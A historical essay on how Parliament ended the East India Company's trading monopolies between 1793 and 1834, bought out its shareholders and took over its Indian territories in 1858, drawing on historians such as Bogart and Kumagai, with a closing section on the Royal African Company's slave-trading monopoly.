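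The evidence on public finance is fairly direct. Tax revenue per head grew by over 60% between 1690 and 1750, and from the middle of the century the government could sell the Three Percent Consol, a standard 3% bond with no fixed repayment date. The company had lent to the government in each major war up to 1750, but did not have to in the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. But that is only one war, and North's demand for £2 million shows that the government was still tempted to seek money from the company after its other borrowing became cheaper.

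Bogart's argument about political stability relies on the long Whig majority after 1715 and the company's efforts to befriend the Whigs. Of the company's directors in the Commons, 67% were Whigs in the Parliament of 1722–27, 28% in 1727–34, and 83% by 1741–47. But there were never more than nine such directors, so one or two people could change the percentage a lot. The timing also fits the argument badly, because the company's ties to the Whigs were weakest in 1730, when it defeated its rivals and gained a thirty-three-year extension.

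Shipping offers a broader test of both causes. Using yearly figures for 1601 to 1795, Bogart found that the company's tonnage grew more slowly after a change of Lord Chancellor, during wars in Europe or America, and when the fleet was large relative to tax revenue. None of these had a significant effect on Dutch company shipping, so a general slump in Asian trade is unlikely to explain the pattern. Changes of Lord Chancellor and wars mattered mainly before 1689, and the strength of public finances mattered mainly afterward. These results concern investment, though, and shipping could slow for reasons unrelated to the charter, such as the added danger of voyages during war.

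Bogart and Del Angel studied individual ships, which private owners leased to the company. Before 1700, a ship that returned within a year of a change of monarch was more likely to leave the trade permanently. After 1700, such ships tended only to delay their next voyage. Bogart and Del Angel attribute this change to Parliament's control over the monarchy, and the result is consistent with the end of royal licences. It also suggests that much of the improvement came while party conflict was still bitter and the government still relied on the company for loans, decades before 1744.

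The security that Bogart describes was also narrow. It covered the company's trading monopoly, which Parliament respected, but not its profits. In 1767, while the guarantee was still in force, the government demanded £400,000 a year from the company and capped its dividends, because the company had begun to collect the taxes of Bengal. By 1772 the company owed £1 million in unpaid taxes and needed a government loan.

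Pettigrew and Van Cleve explain the company's survival differently. They argue that after the Revolution the state protected the companies that served its imperial interests, whatever people thought of monopoly in principle. The East India Company had built the beginnings of an English government in Asia and supplied military goods at home. The Royal African Company could not do the same, and Parliament opened most of its trade. Politics and public finance alone do not easily explain this difference, because both companies dealt with the same ministers and treasury. Usefulness to the state also helps explain the bargain of 1781, when North badly needed money but needed the company's army in India even more.

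## The East India Company loses the India trade, 1793 to 1813

In 1793 Parliament extended the East India Company's monopoly for twenty years but made the company carry a limited amount of cargo for other merchants. At the next renewal, in 1813, Parliament opened the India trade to all British merchants. The company kept the China trade and the government of its Indian territories for another twenty years.

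### The renewal of 1793

The government's negotiator was Henry Dundas, president of the Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the company's rule in India. According to Bogart, Dundas was open to freeing exports from Britain but wanted the company to keep its monopoly of imports, because he thought this the best way to bring surplus Indian tax revenue to Britain. The company spent part of the taxes it collected in Bengal on Indian goods, which it then sold in London. Cuenca-Esteban (2006), in *India's contribution to the British balance of payments, 1757-1812*, quotes Dundas's warning against rashly changing "a current which is turning the greatest wheel of British commerce".

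War with France was also approaching, and the government wanted the company's help to defend India. Kumagai (2008), in *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests*, cites the further argument that the company's armed convoys could protect the trade from French privateers. Of the 69 MPs connected with the company in 1790, 35 supported the prime minister, William Pitt, who would have found it harder to govern without them.

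Manufacturers and merchants outside London lobbied against the monopoly, but they wanted different things. Kumagai, in *The Making of the 'Free Trade Nation'*, describes woollen makers in Exeter who mainly wanted the company to buy their cloth finished instead of half-processed. Glasgow's merchants asked for permission to trade in their own ships and for a ban on cheap Indian cloth. Manchester's muslin makers wanted protection from Indian muslin. Dundas proposed forbidding the use of muslin in Britain, then dropped the idea because he thought it would encourage smuggling.

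Private traders in London and India did better, because the government already wanted to solve the problem they raised. In the 1780s the company shipped only 27% of India's exports to Europe, according to figures that Kumagai reproduces. British merchants sailing under foreign flags, in breach of the monopoly, shipped another 27%, and foreign companies shipped 38%. Dundas hoped to draw some of this business into legal trade through London.

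The act of 1793 required the company to reserve 3,000 tons of space a year in its ships for private goods, at reduced freight rates. In *War, politics and India* (2009), the historian Anthony Webster writes that the company's supporters saw this as a modest response to the illegal trade and a small concession to placate the provinces. He still considers it an important victory because it recognised that merchants outside the company had some right to the trade.

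The act also required the company to pay the government £500,000 a year towards its accumulated debts, but only after it had paid its shareholders a 10% dividend. The company never paid most of this money, because twenty years of war left little after the dividend. By the directors' own account, its debt in India grew from £8 million in 1793 to about £32 million in 1808. According to Hansard, one member complained in the debates of 1813 that the company had never followed the act's rules for disposing of its profits.

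### How the private traders came to want more

The 3,000 tons mattered most to the agency houses, British private firms in India that had grown rich by trading between Asian ports. In the late 1780s the governor-general, Charles Cornwallis, had barred the company's administrators from trading on their own account, in return for higher salaries. The administrators still had savings to send home, so they lent the money to the agency houses and collected repayment from the houses' agents in Britain. The houses used the loans for trade and needed ships to carry the goods.

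The company controlled those ships, and private merchants found its freight expensive, its service inflexible and their share of the space too small. The ships were costly partly because their owners had built them large enough to serve in war. The shipbuilders and owners who profited from this had influence over company policy and resisted cheaper arrangements. The agency houses asked to use their own Indian-built ships instead.

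They found an ally in Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, who wanted more private trade between India and London. A publisher reprinted his 1800 argument as *Letter from the Marquis Wellesley* to influence the 1812 debate on renewing the charter. Dundas was more cautious. In a letter of April 1800, summarised in *Heads of Papers* (1801), he pressed the directors to settle the dispute over private trade and Indian-built ships, but said he was not attacking the monopoly as a whole.

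Cuenca-Esteban finds that private imports from India to London nevertheless rose sharply between 1793 and 1807, eventually at the company's expense, before Napoleon's blockade of British trade with Europe reversed the pattern. American merchants gained too, as Bengal's exports to the United States rose from about 1.2 million rupees in 1798–99 to 6.1 million two years later. Glasgow's merchants complained that an act of 1797 allowed friendly foreigners to trade with India while British subjects could not.

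The private traders in London, however, wanted only cheaper access to India for themselves, with every return cargo still landing in London. When merchants in Liverpool and Glasgow demanded the right to bring Indian goods into their own ports, the London traders sided with the company. The concession of 1793 had created a group that wanted the monopoly relaxed, but the people who wanted to relax it most were merchants the concession had done little to help.

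### What ministers demanded in 1808

The talks that produced the act of 1813 began more than five years before the company's term ran out. On 30 September 1808 Robert Dundas, Henry's son and now president of the Board of Control, asked the directors whether they wanted to apply for a new charter. Their exchange appears in *Correspondence and Proceedings in the Negociation for a Renewal*, a collection of letters printed in 1812.

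On 16 December the directors defended the existing system, in which the company governed its territories and held what they called a "regulated monopoly" of the trade. They wanted a new term as long as the last one, starting when the last one ended. They also wanted the public to help pay off the Indian debt, and argued that the company should not pay for wars it had not ordered.

Dundas replied on 28 December. He was content to leave the government of India with the company, because the arrangement worked and direct rule by the Crown might endanger the constitution at home. But he could not promise ministers' support for any renewal that kept British merchants and manufacturers out of the India trade, though he made an exception for China. Dundas described his remarks as preliminary, and ministers had not yet agreed a plan, but the settlement of 1813 followed the same lines.

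The directors had presented trade and government as parts of one system, and their best argument for this was the need to move money. The company had to pay dividends and other bills in London, while much of its income came from taxes in India. CAPASIA's *Free Trade, the Abolition of Monopoly* reports that Richard Cox, a former company employee in Bengal, warned a parliamentary committee in 1813 that closing the company's trading posts, known as factories, would disrupt its purchases and delay the transfer of revenue to Britain. He did not think private merchants' bills of exchange (orders to pay in another place) could handle these transfers.

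The company's critics concluded the opposite from the same facts, arguing that a private merchant could not compete fairly for cloth when the rival buyer also ruled the country. Poor weavers took cash advances from the company's local agent and then had to work only for the company. Cox himself said he had 1,500 weavers available, counting only heads of families.

Cox's argument was a good reason for the company to go on trading, but a weaker one for keeping everyone else out. The company could still buy goods in Bengal and sell them in London after private merchants entered the market, though it might make less money. The directors needed to show that competition would cut the proceeds so far that the company could no longer pay its bills, and Robert Dundas evidently did not think it would.

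### The campaign of 1812

Serious bargaining resumed in December 1811, eight months after Parliament had given the company notice. On 21 March 1812, Robert Dundas, who had inherited the title Lord Melville, told the directors that the government had a "fixed intention" not to support the exclusive trade on its existing terms. Kumagai reports that the two sides had by then agreed on the main points. The company would keep its exclusive trade with China, and private merchants could export to India from the outports (British ports other than London), but imports from India would still have to land in London.

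The provincial towns were organising at the same time. On 21 February Thomas Attwood, the high bailiff of Birmingham, wrote to Glasgow urging its merchants to get nearby towns to petition. Birmingham sent similar letters to Liverpool, Bristol, Edinburgh and Dublin. The charter's expiry gave all these places the same deadline. In a petition that Hansard printed in April, merchants said they were looking forward anxiously to the "approaching expiration" of privileges that Parliament had granted only for a limited period.

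Kumagai counts about 55 towns and regions that petitioned against renewal between March and June 1812, 22 of them in Scotland. Bogart reports 130 petitions for open trade and dates them to 1813, so his figure may include later rounds of the campaign.

The towns also sent representatives to London, where they lobbied together as the General Deputation. Glasgow told its representatives to demand open trade with both India and China, equal rights for every British port, and permission for merchants to keep agents in India. On 10 April they met the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and learned that he might give way on imports if they could show that customs officers outside London would collect duties reliably. Glasgow sent for the chief magistrate of Port Glasgow, where ships paid duties, to supply the evidence.

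On 27 April Lord Buckinghamshire, who had replaced Melville at the Board of Control, wrote to the company that imports from India would not have to go to London. The directors replied that letting ships return to many ports would lead to the smuggling of Chinese tea, which would ruin the company. The shareholders resolved that they had heard of the change with "deep concern and surprise". On 6 May London merchants, shipowners, shipbuilders and rope makers petitioned the Commons about the renewal. But on 9 May Perceval told the General Deputation that Buckinghamshire had written with his agreement.

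Two days later John Bellingham shot Perceval dead. Ministers had already decided not to introduce a bill that session, partly because so little of it was left, and the towns' representatives went home.

### The Act of 1813

Lord Liverpool became prime minister, and an election followed in October. Buckinghamshire stayed at the Board of Control and did not change his views. On 24 December he told the directors that the outports had "established a claim" against keeping all imports in London. Customs officials had advised that smuggling would grow, but no faster than the trade itself, and had recommended using only large ports with proper facilities.

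Both sides petitioned again in the new year. Hansard prints a petition from the City of London, which was alarmed that ministers insisted on wider import rights in any settlement. According to Hansard, Melville presented petitions against renewal from Edinburgh and Greenock to the Lords. He had moved to the Admiralty but was still publicly helping the campaign.

Lord Castlereagh, who led for the government in the Commons, introduced the proposals on 23 March 1813. About fifty witnesses gave evidence over the next two months, most of them for the company. The General Deputation called none of its own. It feared that a long inquiry would push the bill into another session, and ministers wanted to finish quickly so they could concentrate on the war.

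The towns also tried hard to open the China trade. By the end of March, Glasgow's committee had little hope of this and told its representatives to seek a shorter China monopoly, of seven or ten years. Parliament gave the company twenty years, in a bill that received royal assent on 21 July.

From 10 April 1814 any British subject could trade with India in ships of at least 350 tons, under a licence from the company's directors. Only the company could trade with China or import tea. Private merchants could bring Asian cloth into ports outside London only for re-export, so London kept the home market for that cloth. The company still governed its Indian territories, and Britons living there were subject to its local governments.

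The act also required the company to keep separate accounts for trade and government. In Hansard, one member predicted that this would achieve nothing because the company would charge everything to its political account, and another answered that the Board of Control would prevent that. The rule shows that Parliament had rejected the directors' argument that trade and government belonged together, although it let the company continue to do both.

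### Lobbying and the war

Historians disagree about why the company lost the India trade, partly because ministers made two decisions at different times. In 1808 Robert Dundas asked for private merchants to be admitted, and ministers decided to admit them no later than March 1812. They did not decide to allow imports at ports outside London until April 1812.

Kumagai gives most of the credit to the provincial lobby, and the evidence that it influenced the second decision is strong. Ministers had meant to keep imports in London, but they changed their minds within three weeks of the arrival of the towns' representatives. Buckinghamshire later wrote that the representatives' arguments had led the government to revise its plan. George Rose, the vice-president of the Board of Trade, said early in April that the whole subject was new to him. On 13 April he told the representatives that he had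 read everything they had sent him and expected the India trade to be opened.

The lobby explains less about the first decision, because ministers made it when the national campaign had barely begun. Kumagai accepts that the London merchants and agency houses did more than the provinces to open the export trade. The provinces also failed to end the Company's monopoly of the China trade, even though Rose supported them.

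Webster puts more weight on the war. In Kumagai's summary of his account, ministers wanted to control inflation and secure cheap food and raw materials to prevent unrest. Hansard's *Petitions From Walsall And Nottingham* includes a complaint from Walsall that most of Europe was closed to British goods and that the quarrel with the United States had made matters worse. In the Midlands, workers had smashed more than a thousand stocking frames by February 1812.

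Kumagai replies that the petitioners had raised the same concerns. The petitioners employed the workers who might riot, and John Gladstone of Liverpool urged ministers to replace American cotton with Indian. This is a fair point, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate, because hardship led the towns to petition and may also have made ministers more willing to listen.

The timing counts against the war as the main explanation. The company's guaranteed term ran until 1814, so opening the trade could bring no relief for two years. Ministers went ahead even though by 1813 the economy was improving and the campaign was losing support. Excluding the Chamber of Commerce, only 33 of the 95 subscribers who had first paid for Glasgow's lobbying paid again. War had also been a reason to keep the monopoly in 1793, when Dundas wanted the company's help against France. By 1813 ministers had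 found a way to keep that help and still end the company's hold on the trade, by leaving it in charge of its army and territories.

### Free-trade ideas and customs revenue

Some ministers had come to believe in free trade. Bogart quotes a letter in which Melville argued that if the company traded less efficiently than private merchants, its monopoly was unjust to Britain and to the people of British India. If it traded well, he argued, its large capital and its position in India would let it beat its rivals without a monopoly. This answered Dundas's old defence of the monopoly without denying that the company did useful work. Many petitioners also objected on principle. In Hansard's *Petitions from Preston, Dumfries, Bristol*, those from Preston called the monopoly "impolitic and unjust in its principle".

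But both sides applied the principle selectively. Ministers kept the China monopoly, although Melville's argument applied equally well to it. Cotton manufacturers had wanted to keep Indian cloth out in 1793, and stopped asking for this only after high duties had largely kept it out. Many of Glasgow's campaigners traded with the West Indies and made sure that opening the India trade would not hurt their sugar. After 1814 the duty was 27 shillings per hundredweight on West Indian sugar and 37 shillings on Indian sugar.

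Bogart's customs revenue figures help explain why ministers treated India and China differently. Most duties on goods other than tea came from the India trade.

| Year | Duties on tea | Other East India duties | Tea as share of government revenue | Other duties as share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | £330,503 | £711,493 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 1799 | £579,685 | £864,126 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
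| 1810 | £2,975,471 | £135,076 | 4.5% | 0.2% |

By 1810 the India trade brought the treasury almost no revenue, while Chinese tea brought in nearly £3 million a year. Ministers could therefore take a risk with India that they would not take with China. But private merchants paid duties too, so the revenue did not depend on a monopoly. A monopoly only made the duties easier to collect, because all the goods arrived in one port and went through the company's sales. Revenue from the India trade may also have been unusually low in 1810, because Napoleon's blockade had shrunk the European market for Indian goods.

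The company's finances had also weakened its position. In earlier bargains it had lent or given the government money in return for more years of monopoly. By 1808 it was asking for public help with its debts, and in 1810 it borrowed £1.5 million from the government. In its 1813 petition it reported another £2.2 million of outstanding bills, most due before March 1814. It could no longer offer to buy an extension, so it was now useful to ministers mainly for governing British India, which they were happy for it to keep doing.

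### Perceval's assassination

Bogart suggests that chance also played a part. In April 1812 the company had 89 MPs, of whom 57% supported Perceval's government. After the October election it had 87, of whom only 28% supported Liverpool's. The number of company MPs who supported the government therefore fell from about 51 to about 24. Bogart quotes a company director who was shocked to discover in the debates that "we stood on such weak ground".

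Ministers had decided to open the trade before Perceval was assassinated, so his death did not cause the decision. Robert Dundas had asked for the trade to be opened more than three years earlier, and Perceval had personally agreed to the outports' demands two days before he died. The 51 MPs had not stopped his government from making these decisions, and they would have had to vote against their own leader to reverse them.

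The murder could still have affected the details of the charter. Without it there might have been no election that autumn, and the company would have entered the debates of 1813 with more friends on the government benches. They might have won back the London monopoly of imports. But the figures show which side MPs generally supported, not how they voted on the charter. The 57% was also unusually high. The company's share had been between 37% and 40% in 1802, 1805 and 1806, so some of the fall may have been a return to more usual levels.

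Bogart also cites the company's share price, which fell by nearly 6.4% relative to Bank of England stock between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813. The comparison removes price changes that affected both stocks, such as those caused by a general loss of confidence, so the fall suggests that investors had become more pessimistic about the East India Company in particular.

It cannot show that the assassination was the reason. The period starts more than two weeks after Perceval's death, so it misses the immediate reaction. It runs for ten months, which included the election, Buckinghamshire's letter in December and the introduction of the government's proposals. The period also starts a month after Buckinghamshire told the company that imports could land outside London, so investors may already have allowed for some of the damage.

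The size of the fall is hard to interpret for the same reason. It may mean that investors placed little value on the India monopoly, or that they had long expected the company to lose it. They also had some protection, since Robert Dundas had agreed in 1808 that a new charter should not reduce the value of the company's stock.

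## The East India Company after 1813: the China trade, rule in India and dissolution

The company's remaining powers ended in three ways. Parliament chose not to renew its monopoly of the China trade, which expired in 1834. The company's shareholders gave up the business in return for a guaranteed dividend, which Parliament bought out in 1874. A rebellion ended the company's rule in India in 1858, by which time that rule no longer had a guaranteed term.

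### The India trade as a test

The India trade opened in 1814 while the China trade stayed closed, so both sides could compare the two in their arguments. British exports to India then grew quickly, although the directors had long maintained that open trade would hardly increase British exports because the company already met all the demand in Asia. Kumagai reports that over the first sixteen years, private merchants handled an average of £5.5 million of Indian exports a year, compared with the company's £1.9 million.

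The company now relied on China for its profits. Between 1814–15 and 1828–29 the China trade made between about £760,000 and £1.4 million a year, averaging just above £1 million. The India trade lost money in every year after 1820–21 except 1824–25, and its loss in 1828–29 was about £555,000.

The company continued the India trade partly because it still used goods, most importantly tea, to move Indian tax revenue to London. Adam Smith had expected it to tire of the trade.

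James Cosmo Melvill, the company's auditor, and another official told a Commons committee in 1830 that India was a poor guide to the Chinese market. Britain ruled India, so it could let British cloth in freely while heavy duties kept Indian cloth out of Britain, but it had no such power over China. This was a good reason to doubt the manufacturers' hopes of a huge new market in China, although American merchants were already selling some British goods there. The argument did not, however, explain why tea cost so much in London.

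### The price of tea

The Liverpool East India Association, which represented the port's merchants, compared London and Dutch prices for 1827. Kumagai reproduces the figures, in shillings of twelve pence:

| Tea | London price | Dutch price | London price as a multiple of the Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohea | 1s 7d | 5.4d | 3.5 |
| Congou | 2s 5.8d | 1s 0.9d | 2.3 |
| Hyson | 4s 11d | 2s 7.1d | 1.9 |

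Average London and Dutch prices had been almost equal in the 1770s, but since then the London average had fallen by about a quarter and the Dutch average by about two-thirds. The association was campaigning against the monopoly, and teas sold under the same name could differ in quality, but quality alone is unlikely to explain why the gap grew so much.

An act of 1745 obliged the company to keep tea as cheap in Britain as in neighbouring countries. If the company failed, the Treasury could license other merchants to import tea from Europe. When Liverpool merchants applied for a licence, the Treasury refused on the grounds that a customs act of 1825 had repealed the rule.

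Witnesses before the Commons committee estimated what the monopoly cost the public each year. John Crawfurd, a critic and former company official, put it at £0.98 million, the banker Joshua Bates at £1.5 million, the merchant Thomas Thornely at £1.73 million and Robert Rickards at £2.59 million. Crawfurd had given a much higher figure, more than £1.7 million, in a pamphlet.

All but the lowest of these estimates exceed the company's average profit from China. If the higher estimates are right, British tea drinkers lost more than the company gained. Crawfurd attributed most of the difference to expensive shipping and an extravagant establishment.

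The committee accepted that the company relied on its tea profits to meet obligations that Parliament had imposed, and that foreign merchants had no such obligations. The high price of tea therefore worked partly as a tax to support the company's position in India. The economist J. R. McCulloch answered that the company could send money home by bills of exchange without controlling the tea trade.

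### A campaign with London allies

The provincial towns began organising about five years before the term ran out. Liverpool held a public meeting in January 1829, after lectures by James Silk Buckingham, a newspaper editor whom the company had expelled from India. Glasgow's merchants and manufacturers formed a new association in April. On 9 May delegates from several towns met the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, and within a week his government promised them an inquiry. The Commons appointed its committee in February 1830 and received nearly 190 petitions against renewal by late July.

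Glasgow's West India merchants had been prominent in the campaign in 1812, but few joined the new association. During the 1820s they had been defending the lower duty on West Indian sugar against merchants who imported sugar from India.

The campaign against the company's monopoly had gained more useful allies in London. Private traders there had sided with the company in 1812, but London agency houses had since begun selling provincial manufacturers' cloth in Asia, often paying part of the price in advance. One witness in 1833 thought that about three-quarters of these shipments were financed this way, and that the practice was more common in Glasgow than in Manchester. Both the agency houses and the manufacturers now stood to gain from new markets.

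Bates was a partner in Baring Brothers, one of London's leading merchant houses, and Glasgow's association thought his standing would add weight to his evidence. Crawfurd connected the campaign with British merchants in Calcutta, who paid him £1,500 a year to represent them. Liverpool's committee arranged for 5,000 copies of one of Crawfurd's pamphlets.

Crawfurd's figures were not always reliable. He wrote that the company's exports of woollens to India and China had fallen by 49% between 1814 and 1827. Kumagai points out that Crawfurd did not allow for falling prices. If woollen prices fell by about a quarter, as Kumagai suggests, the quantity fell by only about a third.

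Historians disagree about who defeated the monopoly. Kumagai quotes Greenberg, who credited Manchester, and Cain and Hopkins, who credited merchants in London and India who wanted markets for Indian cotton goods and opium. The new alliance makes it hard to separate these groups. Kumagai thinks the provincial lobby was effective, but accepts that its influence is harder to measure than in 1812–13.

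The campaign probably mattered most in 1829 and 1830, when it helped secure the inquiry and supplied witnesses. Earl Grey's government took office in November 1830, and Charles Grant, its president of the Board of Control, told the company's chairmen that the China monopoly would end. In 1832, when parliamentary reform dominated politics, Glasgow's association suspended its appeals to ministers, with no apparent harm to its cause.

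The tea duties had been a strong reason to keep the monopoly in 1813, and by 1833 they brought in £3 million to £4 million a year. But ministers were now asking how to collect them from private merchants. In March the Board of Control asked whether Glasgow could store tea securely until importers paid the duty. Ministers expected the country to consume 30 million pounds of tea a year after the trade opened. Kirkman Finlay, who led Glasgow's campaign, predicted 40 million and argued for moderate duties.

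### Grant's case and Staunton's warning

Grant introduced the government's plan in the Commons on 13 June 1833. According to Hansard, he said the nation had made up its mind about the monopoly after years of thought, but that he would have opposed the change if he had thought it unjust. Britain had been removing restrictions on trade for fifteen years, and its European rivals were doing the same. He thought the China privilege had reached its "natural termination".

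Sir George Staunton, an MP who had worked for the company in China, wanted Britain to negotiate a treaty with China before the company withdrew. He argued that Chinese officials at Canton, the only port open to British trade, treated foreign merchants arbitrarily, and that the company had influence over the officials only because it bought so much. If negotiations failed, he proposed moving the trade to an island off the Chinese coast. The Commons rejected his resolutions without a vote.

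The Victorian Web notes that the end of the monopoly encouraged private merchants who smuggled Indian opium into China. By 1839 Britain and China were at war, and Britain gained Hong Kong Island as a result. The smuggling was growing before 1834, so the company's departure was not the only cause. But Staunton was right that the company had done diplomatic work that competing merchants could not easily take over.

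### How Parliament bought out the shareholders

The monopoly would have expired in April 1834 whatever the shareholders wanted. But the company would still have owned its warehouses, goods and other commercial property, and could have gone on trading in competition with others. Ministers wanted it to stop trading and had to negotiate a price for that.

The Spectator, a London weekly, reported the early bargaining in March 1833. Grant proposed that the company give up its assets in return for £630,000 a year from Indian revenues. The directors doubted that India could pay, because its government was running a deficit. Grant offered to set aside £1.2 million of the company's commercial assets as a guarantee fund and to let the company govern India for another fifteen years.

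The shareholders debated the terms for seven days in April. Ministers then extended the period of government to twenty years and raised the fund to £2 million, but refused the £3 million the directors had requested. The shareholders accepted on 10 June, and the bill became law on 28 August.

Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* ended the company's exclusive rights to trade with China and to trade in tea on 22 April 1834. It also required the company to close its commercial business and sell whatever it did not need for governing. The closure took time. The Spectator reported that merchants believed the company held enough tea for two and a half years.

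The shareholders received £630,000 a year, a dividend of 10.5% on the company's capital of £6 million. From 30 April 1874 Parliament could buy out the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock. If the company stopped governing India in or after 1854, the shareholders could demand repayment on three years' notice.

| | All shareholders | Holder of £100 of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend | £630,000 | £10 10s |
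| Dividends over forty years | £25.2 million | £420 |
| Redemption payment in 1874 | £12 million | £200 |
| Total | £37.2 million | £620 |
| Guarantee fund at the start | £2 million | £33 6s 8d |

The total of £620 overstates what the deal was worth in 1834, because most of the money would arrive much later. Suppose an investor could earn 3.5% a year elsewhere. The value of the dividends and the final payment in 1834 would then be:

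10.5 × (1 − 1.035⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.035 + 200 × 1.035⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 224 + 51 = £275

The terms can also be read as a loan of £200 at 5.25% interest, or £10 10s a year. That was a generous return when the government could borrow at much lower rates.

The guarantee fund was meant to grow with interest and help pay the £12 million. At 3.5% a year, £2 million would become about £7.9 million in forty years, or £132 for each £100 of stock, leaving £68 to be found elsewhere. The directors' £3 million would have grown to about £11.9 million, almost enough to pay the full amount. Ministers had therefore agreed a price without setting aside enough to be sure of paying it.

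Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost. Before 1834 the dividend had depended largely on tea profits, and therefore on British tea drinkers. Afterwards it was a fixed charge on India's revenues, regardless of harvests or the state of the budget. A shareholder motion against placing this burden on the people of India failed.

In return, the *Government Of India Act* required the company to hold its property in trust for the Crown, for the service of the government of India, and to give up every claim to profit from it except the dividend. The fund came from the company's commercial assets. How far this compensated Indian taxpayers depends on what those assets were worth after subtracting the company's debts, which India also took on. The British Treasury did not have to pay the dividend and gained a more open tea trade.

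### Why the company went on governing

Grant thought the union of trade and government had been the main defect of the company's rule, because Indians could not easily believe that a ruler who was also a merchant had stopped putting profit first. He also thought the company had not watched its spending in India closely enough, because its trade paid the dividend. He believed ending the trade would remove both problems, so he saw no need to end the company's government.

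He called the company's government "sluggish", but said it had protected people and property, and compared it favourably with earlier Indian governments and with other European colonies. The company also shielded India from party politics at Westminster. A minister with direct control of India might have changed Indian policy with every change of government.

Charles Wynn, a former president of the Board of Control, wanted the Crown to choose a smaller number of directors, all with experience of India, but he saw serious objections to handing it the whole government. The free-trade campaigners put little pressure on ministers over the company's rule in India. Glasgow's association told Buckingham that it objected to the company's monopoly and to its combining trade with government, but took no position on its rule. Buckingham thought this was absurd because he believed the company could not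 afford to govern without its tea profits.

The company had limited independence because the act gave the Board of Control authority over everything it did in governing India. The directors asked for Parliament to see their formal protests whenever the board overruled them, but Grant refused. The directors kept most of the administrative work and the right to make many appointments, while ministers made the final decisions on policy.

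### The end of fixed terms in 1853

The company's twenty-year term governing India was due to end on 30 April 1854. In August 1853, Parliament renewed the company's powers in *An Act to provide for the Government of India*, but instead of setting a new term, it let the company govern "until Parliament shall otherwise provide". The existing rules would continue as if the old term had not expired. The act's wording contradicts UK Parliament's historical summary, which lists 1853 among the twenty-year charters.

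The company no longer had to win a renewal every twenty years, but Parliament could now remove it from power at any time. It had neither the notice period nor the guaranteed minimum term that had protected the Bank of England. Its shareholders' claims no longer depended on whether it stayed in power.

The act also gave ministers more influence over the directors. It cut the number of directors from twenty-four to eighteen. The Crown would appoint three of them at first, rising to six as vacancies arose, and each of its appointees needed at least ten years' official service in India. Shareholders still elected the rest, though six of those had to have lived in India for ten years.

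If Parliament had renewed the company's rule in India for another twenty years in 1853, that rule would have run until 30 April 1874, the first date on which Parliament could buy out the dividend. Both could then have ended together. Parliament instead set no end date for the company's rule, which made it easier to end that rule before the dividend.

### The rebellion and the transfer to the Crown

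In 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army rebelled, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. The trigger was a rumour that new rifle cartridges, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with fat from animals that Hindus or Muslims could not touch or eat. The company had also annexed the state of Oudh the year before, and UK Parliament blames the revolt on the company's high-handed rule and insensitivity towards Indian religions. The company's forces regained control with great brutality.

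In August 1858 Parliament passed *An Act for the better Government of India*, which put the company's territories under the Queen's direct rule. A secretary of state in London, advised by a council of fifteen, took over from the directors and the Board of Control. The directors elected seven of the council's first members, so some of the old management survived. The secretary of state's salary came from Indian revenues.

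The rebellion was the main reason the takeover came in 1858. Parliament had left the company in charge only five years earlier, and no deadline forced it to reconsider. Earlier legislation had made the change much easier. The company already held its Indian property for the Crown, ministers already controlled its policy, and the 1853 act had set no fixed term for Parliament to cut short. Parliament did not have to buy the territories or repay a loan before taking over.

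The shareholders had little to lose financially, because their dividend continued. They had won the right to demand repayment if the company lost the government of India, but few would have wanted to exchange an annual dividend of £10 10s for £200 that might earn much less elsewhere. The corporation therefore continued for almost sixteen years after it stopped governing India, with little to do except distribute the dividend.

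### Redemption and dissolution

According to Hansard, the Commons ordered the Speaker in March 1873 to notify the company that Parliament would redeem the dividend on 30 April 1874, the first date that the 1833 act allowed. The government could have left the dividend in place, but it was paying the equivalent of 5.25% on the redemption price, so it had good reason to replace the old stock with cheaper borrowing.

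The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* let the secretary of state offer shareholders other government securities in exchange for their dividend. Shareholders received a final partial dividend for 6 January to 30 April 1874. The act also transferred the guarantee fund to the secretary of state and provided for the company's dissolution.

The shareholders complained that the bill would hand over the fund before they had received their money. Hansard reports that the government accepted an amendment to meet their main objection and promised to treat the last representatives of the "great old East India Company" considerately. The company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874.

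## Two trading monopolies that lapsed: the Royal African Company and the Hudson's Bay Company

The Royal African Company and the Hudson's Bay Company relied on temporary grants that ran out because nobody could agree on a replacement. In 1712 the African company lost its income from a tax on competitors, and with it any realistic hope of recovering its monopoly of the English slave trade. In 1859 the Hudson's Bay Company lost its exclusive right to trade in part of north-western America, but it kept a much older charter, which it later gave up for money and land.

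### The slave-trading monopoly before 1698

Charles II chartered the Royal African Company in 1672 to replace a company founded in 1660. The charter gave it the sole English trade with West Africa for a thousand years. The company's main business was buying people in Africa and selling them into slavery in the Americas. According to *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* (Pettigrew, 2014), it shipped almost 150,000 people in the 1670s and 1680s, most of them to Barbados.

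The Royal African Company could seize an interloper's ship and have its own court in Africa decide the case, with no appeal. It lost this power after the Revolution of 1688–89. In *Nightingale v. Bridges*, a case that began in 1689, the company stopped defending a seizure because it did not want judges to examine its charter. In *Dockwray v. Dickenson*, Chief Justice Holt ruled that even an order from the king could not justify a seizure. Horrigan (*Settling the Trade to Africa*, 2016) dates the second case to 1696 and puts the damages the company had to repay at more than £4,300.

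Neither case struck down the monopoly, as Pettigrew and Van Cleve stress, and some independent merchants still paid the company for licences. But once the meaning of Holt's second ruling was clear, independent traders sent out nineteen slaving voyages, compared with the company's eight. The company now needed an act of Parliament. It had given William III some of its shares, but he would not use his power to support its monopoly, though he did so for the East India Company.

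### What the Act of 1698 provided

The *Trade with Africa Act 1697*, whose official title again gives the earlier year, opened the trade to all English subjects from 24 June 1698. Pettigrew and Van Cleve compare it to compulsory licensing. The company could no longer exclude competitors, but competitors had to help pay for its forts.

Anyone sending goods to Africa, including the Royal African Company, paid a 10% duty on the goods' value. The company had to maintain the forts and could spend the duty only on that. Independent merchants, known as separate traders, had a right to the same protection as the company and could set up their own trading posts.

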